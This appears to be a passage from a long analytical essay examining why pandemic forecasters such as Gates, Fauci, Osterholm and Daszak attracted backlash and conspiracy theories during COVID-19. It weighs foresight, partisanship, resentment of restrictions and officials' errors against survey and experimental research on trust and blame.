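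He used the attention partly to criticise his own side. In Washington Square News' *Minnesota prof criticizes public health response at COVID-19 lecture* (2023), he says scientists "far overstated" what they knew about the virus, and he thinks officials made the same mistake with vaccines. The first doses worked very well for some months, but officials presented them as a lasting solution. When vaccinated people fell ill in 2021, "it looked like we lied". Critics of the health agencies had been saying this for years, but the criticism was easier to accept from someone who had not given the official assurances.

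Osterholm's relations with the second Trump administration are much more hostile. He stayed up on election night in 2024 rereading the health sections of Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and told his staff the next morning that he would not retire. In April 2025 CIDRAP started the Vaccine Integrity Project with money from the foundation of Walmart heir Christy Walton. Two months later Kennedy dismissed the members of the committee that advises the CDC on who should receive which vaccines.

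The project took on part of the committee's work. Osterholm explains in Schar School's *Improving Pandemic Readiness With Michael Osterholm And Gregory Koblentz* that his team took three months to review the evidence on vaccines for COVID-19, flu and RSV (a common lung infection), a job that would normally take nine to 12 months. The team published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and medical societies used them to write their own recommendations. This gives Osterholm more influence over vaccination than he had in 2020, but the project can only persuade doctors, not change the government's advice.

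The same year, he and Olshaker published another book, *The Big One*. It follows an imaginary coronavirus that kills about 7 percent of the people it infects, almost the same rate as in Event 201. According to CIDRAP's *Michael T. Osterholm, PhD, MPH*, the *New York Post* chose it as one of the best books of 2025, five years after calling him and Biden's other advisers worse than the disease. The choice is weak evidence that conservatives have forgiven him, because a newspaper's book reviewers do not speak for its editorial writers. Still, it is hard to imagine the paper honouring a book by Fauci.

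Osterholm is more careful about H5N1 than he was in 2007. In 2024, when the virus was infecting American cows and dairy workers, he disagreed with colleagues who thought a pandemic could be imminent. He argued that public health would suffer "another loss of credibility" if experts kept saying so and nothing happened for a year or two.

Most of the preparations Osterholm asked for in 2005 are still missing. In *Foreign Affairs* that year, he imagined a commission, like the one on the September 11 attacks, that would judge after the next pandemic how well leaders had prepared. In Osterholm and Olshaker (2020), *Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold*, he gave his own verdict, "a damning one", and in July 2026 he was still asking for an official review. He told Stanford Medicine that manufacturers would still make most pandemic flu vaccine in hens' eggs and could protect only about 20 percent of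 the world's population in the first year. The Biden administration had set aside $500 million to develop faster vaccines, but the Trump administration withdrew the money.

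## Whether foresight itself invites suspicion

Osterholm and Garrett warned of a pandemic at least as clearly as Gates did, yet neither became the villain of a large conspiracy theory. This counts against the simplest explanation of the backlash, that a correct warning makes people suspect the person who gave it. The explanation is still worth testing, because the accusers of Gates, Fauci and the organisers of Event 201 all treated foresight as a sign of guilt, and psychologists have found habits of mind that could make this inference feel natural.

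### How the argument works

The reasoning behind a claim of foreknowledge usually has four steps:

1. The person described the event before it happened.
2. An innocent person could not have known about it.
3. The person gained from it.
4. So the person knew about it or arranged it.

For Gates and Fauci, steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true unless "the event" changes meaning between them. Both men described a serious outbreak of some kind, but outbreaks are common enough that innocent people had been predicting them for decades. An innocent person could not have known that a coronavirus would appear in Wuhan in late 2019, but neither man described that. Mikki Willis switched between these meanings in his second *Plandemic* film when he presented Fauci's prediction of a "surprise outbreak" as knowledge of COVID-19.

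Step 3 is not much better. Richard Lugar, who wrote about the danger with Barack Obama in 2005, died in April 2019 and gained nothing. Osterholm and Garrett gained an audience. But if being proved right counts as a gain, everyone who ever gave a correct warning gained, and the step doesn't separate the guilty from the innocent. Even a financial interest, which looks more suspicious, often has an ordinary cause. Someone who expects a pandemic will put money into vaccines before it comes, so the expectation explains both the warning and the investment.

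Step 4 conflates the accusation of knowing about an outbreak early with the accusation of causing it. Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor who warned colleagues about the new disease on 30 December 2019, knew of the outbreak before almost anyone else but had no part in causing it.

### How much a warning proves

Probability theory gives a way to measure how much suspicion a warning should add. The odds of guilt after the warning equal the odds before it, multiplied by the chance that a guilty person would give such a warning and divided by the chance that an innocent person would.

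Someone might think there is a one-in-a-million chance that Gates would secretly arrange a pandemic. If a plotter would certainly give a talk like the one in 2015, and an innocent person in his position would have an even chance of giving one, the talk raises the chance of guilt to two in a million. Even this estimate favors the accusers, because a plotter has good reason to keep quiet. If only one plotter in four would give the talk, it should instead halve the original chance, to one in two million.

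These numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends only on their ratio. Innocent people gave such warnings so often that no single warning is strong evidence of a plot.

The argument also overlooks that accusers search for evidence after the event and can choose from decades of speeches, books, films and exercises. If 100 such items each had an independent 2 percent chance of closely resembling the next pandemic, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 percent. Accusers leave out warnings about pandemics that didn't happen, such as Garrett's 2005 article about H5N1.

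By the same arithmetic, suspicion would be reasonable if someone had written privately in October 2019 that a coronavirus would break out in Wuhan in December. If a guilty person would certainly write this and only one innocent person in 100,000 would, the message would raise a one-in-a-million chance of guilt to about 9 percent. That is far from proof, but it would justify a police investigation.

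The closest real case of foresight inviting suspicion is DEFUSE, a rejected 2018 proposal by Daszak and others to put cleavage sites into bat coronaviruses. The proposal was private, it matched an unusual feature of the COVID-19 virus, and its writers had the skills and laboratories for the work. It was reasonable to ask whether anyone had done that work for these reasons, which did not apply to Gates's talk.

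### Pearl Harbor and September 11

Claims of foreknowledge are much older than COVID-19. Some Americans have long believed that President Franklin Roosevelt knew Japan was about to bomb Pearl Harbor in 1941 and let it happen because he wanted to enter the war. Others believe that US officials planned the attacks of September 11, 2001. Uscinski and colleagues found old polls on these ideas and asked the same questions again.

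| Belief | Earlier poll | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt knew of the plans to bomb Pearl Harbor and did nothing | 31% (1991) | 19% |
| US officials planned the September 11 attacks | 19% (2011) | 19% |
| Powerful people purposely created and released the coronavirus | 31% (March 2020) | 29% |

Roosevelt's accusers had more grounds for suspicion than Gates's did. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so the president had private knowledge, although the messages did not identify Pearl Harbor as the target. President George W. Bush learned in a secret briefing in August 2001 that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States. In both cases, people could fairly ask what the government knew. Gates had no comparable secret knowledge and had shared his views publicly.

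There were also public forecasts of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1924 the American general Billy Mitchell reported that Japan might one day attack the base from the air, and in February 1932 the US Navy rehearsed such an attack on a Sunday morning. Few people concluded that Mitchell was in league with Japan. Suspicion fell instead on President Roosevelt, who had made no such forecast but had the power to act. The army court-martialled Mitchell in 1925, but for accusing military leaders of incompetence, and after the war Congress voted him a medal that honoured his foresight.

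The September 11 conspiracy theories relied more on old documents. In September 2000 a Washington think tank called the Project for the New American Century wrote that military reform would be slow without a catastrophe "like a new Pearl Harbor". Believers read this as a confession, partly because several people connected with the group later joined Bush's government. They also pointed to investors who, just before the attacks, had bet that airline shares would fall. The 9/11 Commission found that a single American investor with no ties to al-Qaeda had placed almost all of the bets against United Airlines, while also buying shares in American Airlines.

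### Disliking the bearer of bad news

The argument is poor, but it may still persuade people. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports 11 experiments on how people judge someone who brings them bad news. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, then gave it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost found the colleague less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had no influence on the draw.

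*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several experiments on this reaction. In one scenario, participants imagined hearing from a nurse whether a skin biopsy had found cancer, while a second nurse was there to book the next appointment. When the news was bad, they liked the nurse who delivered it less, but not the second nurse. People liked the messenger even less when the bad news seemed unexpected or senseless. In another scenario, an airline employee announced a three-hour delay, and participants judged the employee especially harshly if they learned that a different plane had taken their flight's slot.

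One experiment produced a suspicion similar to the accusations against Gates. Participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought that the researcher who told them so had been hoping they would lose. John and colleagues suggest that people try to make sense of chance events by finding someone nearby who might have wanted them. Participants disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well.

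A new virus that closed schools around the world was highly unexpected and senseless, so this effect could well have contributed to the hostility. But most of these experiments measured how much people liked the messenger, and a patient can dislike the nurse who delivers a cancer diagnosis without thinking that she caused the cancer. Even the participants who lost the headline game thought only that the researcher wanted them to lose, not that she had rigged the newspaper.

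The people who delivered the bad news in 2020 were also not always the ones who had predicted it. Gates gave his talk five years earlier, when the danger was hypothetical, while the news in 2020 came from whoever spoke at briefings and on television. Democrats came to trust Fauci more during 2020, and most Republicans still trusted Deborah Birx, who delivered much the same news. A general dislike of people who bring bad news should have hurt all of these speakers, among supporters of both parties.

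Stavrova (2018), a psychologist at Tilburg University, studied whether people assume that forecasters want what they predict. In one study, which Stavrova summarised for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, half of 300 Dutch students read that an expert expected a referendum proposal to pass, and the other half read that the expert expected it to fail. People sometimes took such forecasts to reflect the expert's own preferences.

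Many people want each result in a referendum, and their forecasts often lean towards their hopes, so the students had some reason to guess that forecasters wanted the result they predicted. Almost nobody wants a pandemic, and it is unclear whether people would also assume that someone who keeps predicting one is hoping for it.

### Blame for what a person could foresee

Foresight can also increase blame. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) gave participants chains of events that ended badly and asked them to rate how much each event had caused the outcome and how much blame it deserved. In their second experiment, they varied how foreseeable the outcome was and whether the person acted on purpose. Participants rated an action as more of a cause, and more blameworthy, when the outcome was highly foreseeable.

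In a study Gilbert describes, participants read about a character called Julia and rated her as more of a cause of the outcome when she had relevant knowledge than when she did not. Her knowledge led them to imagine ways she could have prevented it. This may explain how people go from "Gates knew" to "Gates could have stopped it".

However, blame does not always depend on foresight. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants judged the person who carried out a crime more harshly than the person who asked for it, even when the harm was harder for both to foresee.

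People also tend to treat harm that someone foresaw as harm that the person intended. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Half read about a company chairman who approves a profitable plan that will harm the environment and says he does not care about the environmental effect. The other half read the same story, except that the plan will help the environment. In the first group, 90.5 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 7.5 percent of the second group said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe's experiment, with 78 people, had found a smaller gap, 82 percent against 23.

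These effects are large, but the chairman caused the harm, whereas Gates and Fauci foresaw a pandemic and asked governments to prepare for one. The research on blame fits Daszak much better, because he had said that bat coronaviruses were dangerous while paying for experiments on them. It also fits Trump's critics, who blamed him more because Fauci's 2017 speech made the pandemic look foreseeable.

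No published experiment seems to have directly tested how people judge someone whose forecast of a disaster came true. Researchers could easily run one by describing an invented epidemic and a public figure, and varying whether the figure had warned of the epidemic, how rich or powerful the figure was, and which party the figure supported. They could then ask participants whether the figure had helped to cause the epidemic. For now, the psychological case that foresight itself creates suspicion rests on analogies with nurses, referendums and company chairmen.

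### Who believed that someone planned the pandemic

Surveys can at least show whether people suspected a plot before they had settled on a culprit. *Why do people believe COVID-19 conspiracy theories?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 2,023 American adults from 17 to 19 March 2020, in which 31 percent agreed that powerful people had purposely created and released the coronavirus. The microchip story about Gates began in those days, and attention to false theories about him peaked in April. If that attention had persuaded many new people that the pandemic was planned, the figure should have risen, but it was 27 percent in June.

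In June only 13 percent thought that Gates was behind the pandemic. Even if every one of them also believed in a deliberate release, about half of the people who believed in one did not blame him. Many Americans, it seems, suspected a plot without needing Gates to be in it. (The March figure is not a perfect starting point, since tweets about Gates and Event 201 had been circulating since January.)

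The best predictor of belief in a deliberate release was conspiracy thinking, a general readiness to see plots behind major events. Uscinski and colleagues measured it by asking people how far they agreed with four statements, such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places". People who scored lowest rejected a deliberate release, while those who scored highest agreed with it on average. People who habitually distrusted experts and official accounts were also more likely to believe in a deliberate release.

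People who believed the virus was released deliberately also tended to believe that the medical establishment hides the dangers of vaccines (the correlation was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match). The belief about vaccines doesn't involve a forecast, so something other than foresight must connect the two.

It is somewhat circular to explain a conspiracy belief by agreement with a statement about secret plots, and the research would be less convincing if it relied only on surveys that asked about both at once. But *Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination* followed Americans from 2018 to 2021 and found that conspiratorial thinking came before opposition to the vaccines. Average conspiracy thinking in the United States was also slightly lower in May 2021 than in 2012, so the pandemic did not make Americans more inclined to see plots in general.

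Belief in a deliberate release of the virus was only slightly more common among Republicans. Party mattered far more for the rival theory that political groups had exaggerated the threat to hurt Trump. *The different forms of COVID-19 misinformation and their consequences* used a June 2020 survey of 1,040 adults to group 11 false or doubtful ideas by how similarly people responded to them. The claim that Gates was behind the pandemic fell into a group of theories not tied to either party.

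That result is hard to reconcile with the microchip poll, in which Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to believe the story. But the questions were different, and the sorting method measures which beliefs go together rather than the gap between the parties. *Psychological, Political, and Situational Factors Combine to Boost COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* found that in April 2020 conspiracy thinking predicted belief in all 11 theories it covered, and that Republicans and independents were also more likely than Democrats to believe them.

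That survey also found that 46 percent of Americans thought Gates was probably or definitely making a tracking device to inject with the vaccine, compared with 28 percent in the microchip poll a month later. A companion paper, *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?*, gives a likely reason. Its 3,019 respondents could answer only "definitely not", "probably not", "probably" or "definitely", whereas about a third of those in the microchip poll said they were unsure. Much of the apparent belief in these stories may come from people who were guessing and had hardly thought about them.

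*Summarising data and factors associated with COVID-19 related conspiracy theories* lists a British survey of 5,114 people in which 20.7 percent endorsed the claim that Gates had created the virus to reduce the world's population. The sample was not random, so the figure may be too high. The claim is a version of the rumour about Gates and population control, which began long before the pandemic.

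Age, income and education are weaker predictors of belief in conspiracy theories. *The sociodemographic correlates of conspiracism* (Enders, Klofstad et al., 2024) surveyed 2,021 Americans about 39 conspiracy theories and found that younger, poorer and less educated people believed slightly more of them. The strongest of these links, with age, had an average correlation of −0.16, so age accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in a typical belief. Black Americans were also somewhat more likely to believe the theories, which the paper connects with a history of discrimination and of real conspiracies against them.

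### People accused without having warned

Having warned of a pandemic was neither necessary nor sufficient for becoming the target of a conspiracy theory about the coronavirus. George Soros was not known for warning about pandemics, yet early theories cast him as a villain alongside Gates. In June 2020, 11 percent of Americans blamed 5G phone technology for spreading the virus, nearly as many as blamed Gates. Osterholm, who had warned of a pandemic, attracted no comparable theory.

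Even the first viral accusation against Gates relied on a patent rather than his talk. The talk was more useful to accusers, though, because it was genuine. A fact-checker can simply call a microchip story false, but has to begin an article about Fauci's speech by admitting that he said the words. The genuine remarks probably helped the accusations reach people who would have ignored an unsupported rumour, and some of them may have been persuaded.

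Event 201 is the best evidence that foresight itself can invite suspicion. Few people had heard of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which ran the exercise, before 2020, and nobody had much reason to resent it. The exercise attracted suspicion within weeks of the outbreak because it resembled what was happening, although Gates's sponsorship must have contributed. Gates, Fauci and Van Ranst either had enemies already or made them during the pandemic for other reasons. Their foresight mostly determined what they were accused of, and had much less to do with why people wanted to accuse them.

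## Whether party, power or error explains the backlash

Something other than the warners' foresight may explain why so many people wanted to accuse them. Party leaders may have turned their supporters against the warners, or people may have blamed the warners for burdensome restrictions. The warners may also have earned distrust by making mistakes and concealing information.

These explanations overlap, but they predict different patterns of backlash. If party cues caused most of the backlash, people who had warned of a pandemic should have lost support among one party's supporters and kept it among the other's. If the cause was power, people should have turned against anyone they associated with the restrictions, including officials who had never warned of a pandemic. If it was error, supporters of both parties should have reacted, and the people with the least accurate records should have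 faced the most backlash.

### Trust in science by party

Americans' trust in science began to divide along political lines long before the pandemic. Since the 1970s, the General Social Survey has asked Americans how much confidence they have in the people running the scientific community. Milkoreit and Smith (2024), in *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States*, used its data from 1972 to 2022 to estimate how likely liberals and conservatives were to answer "a great deal", after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and education. The estimates for the two groups rose and fell together for about two decades, then diverged gradually from the 1990s and abruptly after 2018.

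In 2016 the figure was 52 percent for liberals and 37 percent for conservatives. By 2022 it was 60 and 30 percent, so the gap had doubled, and slightly more than half of the increase came from liberals becoming more confident. (Liberals had reached 72 percent in 2021, but the survey moved mostly online that year, which may have affected the answers.) Democrats and Republicans showed much the same pattern.

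The political split in confidence in science began in the 1990s, so nothing a warner did in 2020 could have started it. Conservatives' confidence in science fell by seven points, while Fauci lost the trust of about half of all Republicans in two years. The surveys asked different questions, but the smaller decline can't account for a loss that large. Few Americans rejected science outright. *The surprising truth about trust in science* reports that more than 80 percent still had at least some confidence in the scientific community.

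The party gap in confidence in scientists has outlasted the emergency. In results published in January 2026, Pew Research Center found that 90 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Pew reports that the gap has been about this wide in each of its surveys since 2021, although Fauci retired in 2022 and Trump returned to office in 2025.

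*COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* (Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy, 2021) followed the same panel of Americans every month from March to August 2020, so it could show individuals changing their minds, which surveys of different people each time can't do. About 1,000 people took the first survey, and between 608 and 762 took each later one. On a seven-point scale, Republicans began with a less favourable view of a future COVID-19 vaccine than Democrats, 4.57 against 5.39. Republicans' view then worsened by about 0.09 points a month, while Democrats' view barely changed.

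Republicans also became less willing to get a flu shot. Nothing had gone wrong with flu vaccines that spring, and there was no COVID-19 vaccine to mandate, so neither error nor power easily explains the change. A simple version of the party explanation doesn't fit well either, because from May Trump was promoting a crash programme to produce a vaccine.

Over the six months, Democrats in the panel grew more worried about the virus and Republicans did not, which may explain why Republican support for a COVID-19 vaccine fell. Someone who hears from trusted politicians and broadcasters that a disease is a minor threat has less reason to want a vaccine against it, even if the same politicians are paying for one. This is only a plausible reading of the data. The sample came from an online work site and leaned Democratic, and the decline in Republican support was barely statistically significant.

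### How politics affects whom people believe

Experiments give better evidence that political disagreement causes distrust. In Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, participants had to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps", an invented category. They saw how four advisers classified the shapes, and also whether each adviser shared their opinions on political questions. Two of the advisers agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political questions and two on only 20 percent. Within each pair, one was right about 80 percent of the shapes and the other was guessing. (The advisers were really computer programs, and the categories were random.)

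Participants then chose whose answers they wanted to see for new shapes. They expected a bonus for doing well, so they had a reason to choose the most accurate adviser. If they had no preference, they would have picked each adviser 25 percent of the time.

| Adviser | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the participant's politics, good at shapes | 33% | 33% |
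| Shared the participant's politics, guessing | 30% | 27% |
| Opposed politics, good at shapes | 24% | 23% |
| Opposed politics, guessing | 13% | 18% |

Participants preferred to hear from political allies in both experiments. Their preference for an ally who was guessing over an opponent who knew the answers was statistically significant only in the first, but in both they rated the guessing ally as better at the task than the skilled opponent. About four in ten recruits never reached this stage because they couldn't reliably tell which advisers shared their views, so the effect may be weaker among people who pay less attention to politics.

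*Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on a subject people care about. The 1,776 participants judged a researcher who had written a bestselling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience or a degree in mechanical engineering and little experience. The researcher's opinion on abortion affected trust more than twice as much as the qualifications did. People trusted an engineer who agreed with them more than a doctor who didn't, and this bias was about equally strong on both sides of the abortion debate.

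The experiment closest to the warners' situation is about the scientific journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, mainly because of Trump's handling of the pandemic. In the summer of 2021, Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new page design.

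Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for one short message. When the survey offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37 percent of Trump supporters who had read about the page design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. The journal gained very little trust among Biden supporters, and hardly anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

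Trump supporters' trust in American scientists also fell, but by only about 0.15 standard deviations, so most of the lost trust was in the journal that had taken a side. Fauci's case is similar. Republican trust in him fell much further than confidence in science did, and fell again after he went to work for Biden. The finding also suggests that Gates lost trust among Trump supporters by criticizing Trump, and Osterholm by serving on Biden's advisory board, however justified each decision was.

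Zhang measured opinions only once, minutes after people had read the message, so the effect may have faded. None of these experiments measured hatred. Sending a scientist a death threat is far more extreme than no longer reading a journal, and experiments like these provide little evidence of how people go from one to the other.

### Countries with less party conflict over the virus

The American split was not inevitable. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* (Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues, 2023) reports a June 2021 survey in which about 2,000 British adults said whether they trusted scientists more or less than at the start of the pandemic. A third said more, and only 7 percent said less. Respondents also answered the question about geologists, as a check on whether they had simply become more generous towards all experts, and 90 percent reported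 no change.

Opinion of genetic scientists polarized in Britain. People who recalled distrusting them before the pandemic tended to say they now distrusted them more, and those who recalled trusting them tended to say they now trusted them more. Whether someone was on the left or the right made no difference to the change. The finding relies on people remembering their earlier opinions correctly, and a person who is angry at scientists today may wrongly recall having always been suspicious.

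The party explanation is harder to apply to Finland. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years*, analysed five surveys with 5,448 responses in total, taken between April 2020 and March 2022. Trust in the national health institute, THL, was high and rose, but supporters of the right-wing populist Finns Party trusted it much less. After adjustment for age, gender and education, a Social Democrat's odds of saying THL had handled the crisis well were nearly five times those of a Finns Party supporter.

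Yet the Finns Party's leaders had mostly avoided making the pandemic a party issue, and no major Finnish party opposed vaccination. The researchers suggest that people who distrusted health authorities had already joined the Finns Party, which has a history of scepticism about science. If so, some of the link between party and distrust comes from distrustful people choosing certain parties, not from party leaders making them distrustful.

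Some American evidence supports this too. Surveys from the spring of 2020, reported in *A darkening spring*, found that people who already distrusted medical scientists and Democratic politicians were more likely to doubt the danger of COVID-19 before the first wave of cases arrived. Existing distrust can't be the whole explanation in the United States, because most Republicans trusted Fauci at first. But many people in Trump's audience were ready to agree with him.

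### Blame for restrictions

People lost jobs, schooling and time with dying relatives because of the restrictions. They were likely to blame someone, and an adviser who appears on television every evening is easier to blame than a virus or a committee.

People do blame those in charge, even leaders they voted for. Aassve, Capezzone and colleagues (2024), in *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis*, surveyed roughly 970 Americans up to three times in 2020. Trump voters' trust in the federal government fell after the first wave of deaths, as they came to hold their own leader more responsible for the crisis. In an experiment just before the election, Trump voters who read negative information about the country's record trusted the federal government less, whereas pure party loyalty would have led them to dismiss the information.

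In Finland, THL mainly supplied data and advice, while the health ministry was responsible for managing the pandemic. The odds that a Finn would say THL had done well doubled in the two years to March 2022. The ministry's rating fell in 2020 and did not recover until 2022. This is what the power explanation predicts, but Jallinoja and colleagues also mention that the government was slow to recommend masks in autumn 2020, which was a use of power and possibly also an error.

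A better test is to compare people who had warned of a pandemic and held office during COVID-19 with those who had warned of one but held no office. George W. Bush, who had warned Americans about pandemic flu in 2005, held no office in 2020, and people who rediscovered his speech mostly praised it. Garrett, who also held no office, attracted little recorded hostility. Osterholm became a national target only when he joined Biden's advisory board, and the attacks subsided once it was clear that his lockdown proposal would not become policy.

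Officials who had never been known for pandemic warnings also faced hostility, which supports the same conclusion. Amy Acton, Ohio's health director, signed the state's stay-at-home order under a Republican governor. Protesters, some armed, gathered outside her home, and she resigned in June 2020. In June 2021, two men grabbed Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a London park and filmed it. Britain's government and main opposition party had both supported the lockdowns, so a dispute between their leaders can't explain that attack.

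The power explanation needs a qualification, though, because the backlash depended on whom people saw as responsible. Neither Fauci nor Van Ranst could order anyone to stay at home. Governors and mayors issued those orders in the United States, and ministers did in Belgium. Yet Van Ranst seems to have attracted more hatred than many of the politicians who took his advice.

Two cases don't fit this explanation. Deborah Birx held a White House post and recommended much the same restrictions as Fauci, but most Republicans still trusted her in September 2020. Gates had no say over lockdowns anywhere. His power came from his money, and the stories about him concerned vaccines and surveillance, not closed schools. The explanation covers him only if it includes any power that people resent, and then it is hard to say whom it would exclude.

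Party and power are also hard to separate as explanations. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports a Pew survey in which Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in policy debates. So when an expert takes a government role, many Republicans object before the expert says anything about a virus.

### Whether the distrust was earned

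The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee make the fullest argument that health officials brought distrust on themselves. *In Covid's Wake* (2025) concludes that science became politicised and that dissent was "driven to the margins". They wrote mainly for American liberals, who had tended to see the critics as the problem.

Their case begins with the plans governments had before 2020. Floyd (2025), summarising the book for Princeton's alumni magazine, writes that governments abandoned those plans under the influence of Wuhan's lockdown, and that the new policies fell hardest on essential workers and poorer families. The people who favoured long closures could often work from home. Tocqueville 21's *ABC Interview* (2025) describes them as a "laptop class" that suspended democratic debate and went far beyond conventional public health advice. The organisers of Event 201 had recommended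 keeping travel and trade going, which supports the point about earlier plans.

Macedo and Lee also devote a chapter, "Noble lies?", to misleading statements by health officials. Fauci's herd-immunity figures are a good example of such statements and gave people of either party a reason to trust him less.

Some of the officials now accept part of this criticism. Francis Collins, the former NIH director, said "We totally blew it" in Allen (2025), *As COVID ‘contrarians’ take power, experts warn we’re even less prepared*. He said public health officials had attached "zero value" to whether their measures ruined the economy or kept children out of school, and wished they had said "we don't know" more often. Ten experts Allen interviewed largely agreed that the health establishment lost public trust after bungling its early response.

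The argument is weaker on whether the restrictions worked. Lee recalls thinking early on that the virus "didn't look containable to me", according to Princeton SPIA (2025). But restrictions can save lives by slowing a virus that nobody can contain, especially when a vaccine is on the way. Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist in Philadelphia, told Allen that flu and RSV all but disappeared in late 2020, which shows that keeping people apart reduced the spread of respiratory viruses. It doesn't show whether long school closures did more good than harm, and on that question Macedo and Lee have a strong case.

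#### The reply from uncertainty

Defenders of the health agencies reply that officials had to change their advice because the facts kept changing. Up to half of infected people had no symptoms, immunity faded after both infection and vaccination, and each new variant behaved differently. The biologist Joshua Weitz told Allen that "the deck was stacked against public health".

As with Fauci's advice on masks, this is a better defence of the reversals than of the earlier confidence. In mid-April 2020 one prominent American model projected that the outbreak would be over by 4 August, with just over 60,000 deaths. By that date the United States had recorded more than 150,000. *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* notes that the model's forecasts of daily deaths were the lowest in a large collection of professional forecasts, so the disagreement among experts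 was visible at the time.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Kreps and Kriner varied how much uncertainty people heard about in COVID-19 projections and who criticised the scientists. Emphasising uncertainty reduced trust in some situations. Playing it down could raise support for science-based policies at first, but a later reversal in the projections could cancel the gain or leave trust lower than before.

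So an official who wanted people to stay at home in April 2020 had an incentive to sound certain, and would suffer for it later. Kreps and Kriner also found that criticism from Democratic politicians damaged trust in science more than criticism from Republicans did. People probably expected Republicans to attack the models and took more notice when Democrats did. If so, Trump's attacks on scientists may have persuaded fewer people than their number suggests, at least outside his own party.

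*National health governance, science and the media* compares Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which handled uncertainty differently in 2020. German politicians repeatedly said their information was limited, which made it easier for them to change their advice later. Public confidence in the government's response fell between the first and second waves in all three countries, about half as much in Germany as in the United Kingdom. But it fell least in Sweden, where people thought it inappropriate to stress uncertainty because that could cause fear. The comparison doesn't clearly support the idea that candour protects trust, and it can't settle the question because the three countries had different death rates and policies.

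In the Finnish surveys, THL's ratings rose even though it changed its position on masks in 2020 and on the AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021. Finns trusted the institute before the pandemic, which may have helped them see new advice as a normal part of science. But Americans had also trusted Fauci at first, so the difference probably came from the political fight over each reversal as well as the reversal itself.

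#### Distrust beyond the pandemic's leaders

The loss of trust was not limited to people who had advised on restrictions. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, drew on surveys of more than 440,000 Americans. The share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024. (The survey stopped asking specifically about the handling of COVID-19 in 2022, which may account for a little of the drop.)

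Party explains only part of the fall in trust. In the spring and summer of 2023, about 51 percent of Democrats in the sample had a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals, compared with 39 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of independents and others. The overall figure three years earlier was 71.5 percent, so trust almost certainly fell among Democrats too.

Poorer, less educated and rural Americans had less trust in doctors and hospitals than others, and taking party into account barely changed this. This roughly fits Macedo and Lee's argument about the burdens of the restrictions, although some of these groups may already have been less trusting before 2020. But the reasons people gave had little to do with lockdowns. Among 200 people with little or no trust, 35 percent said that money came before patients, and 27.5 percent complained of poor or negligent care. Some of the hostility towards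 the warners probably drew on grievances like these, which the warners had not caused.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets out the main cases on each point.

| | Warning | Office or money | Clash with party leaders | Documented error or concealment | Backlash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | A fast-spreading germ, probably flu, within 20 years | Foundation worth $46.8 billion, no office | Criticised Trump's government from March 2020 | Expected a vaccine to take longer | Microchip story that 28% of Americans believed |
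| Event 201's organisers | A detailed but invented coronavirus pandemic | No authority over policy | None of note | None that mattered | Accused of planning the pandemic |
| Van Ranst | None, only a lecture on handling the press | Advised the Belgian government | Long feud with Flemish nationalists | Chose a death figure for its effect | Weeks in a safe house |
| Fauci | A surprise outbreak under Trump | Ran NIAID, advised two presidents | Trump, from April 2020 | Early mask advice, herd-immunity figures, misleading testimony | Threats, collapse of Republican trust, contempt vote |
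| Daszak | Bat coronaviruses in China | Federal research grants, no office | Trump ended his grant; both parties later criticised him | Late report, undisclosed interest | Threats, five-year funding ban |
| Osterholm | A pandemic, probably flu, at any time | Seat on Biden's advisory board from November 2020 | Conservatives attacked his lockdown proposal | Forecast a record surge that never came | Death threats, a few days as a national target |
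| Garrett | New diseases, then H5N1 flu | None | Called Trump a "buffoon" | Expected H5N1 to cause a pandemic, played down masks | Accusations of fearmongering |

The backlash is hard to predict from how specific a warning was. Daszak's warning was the most accurate and Fauci's was vague, but both men faced official punishment or the threat of it. Van Ranst had not predicted anything, yet he was in more immediate danger than anyone else in the table.

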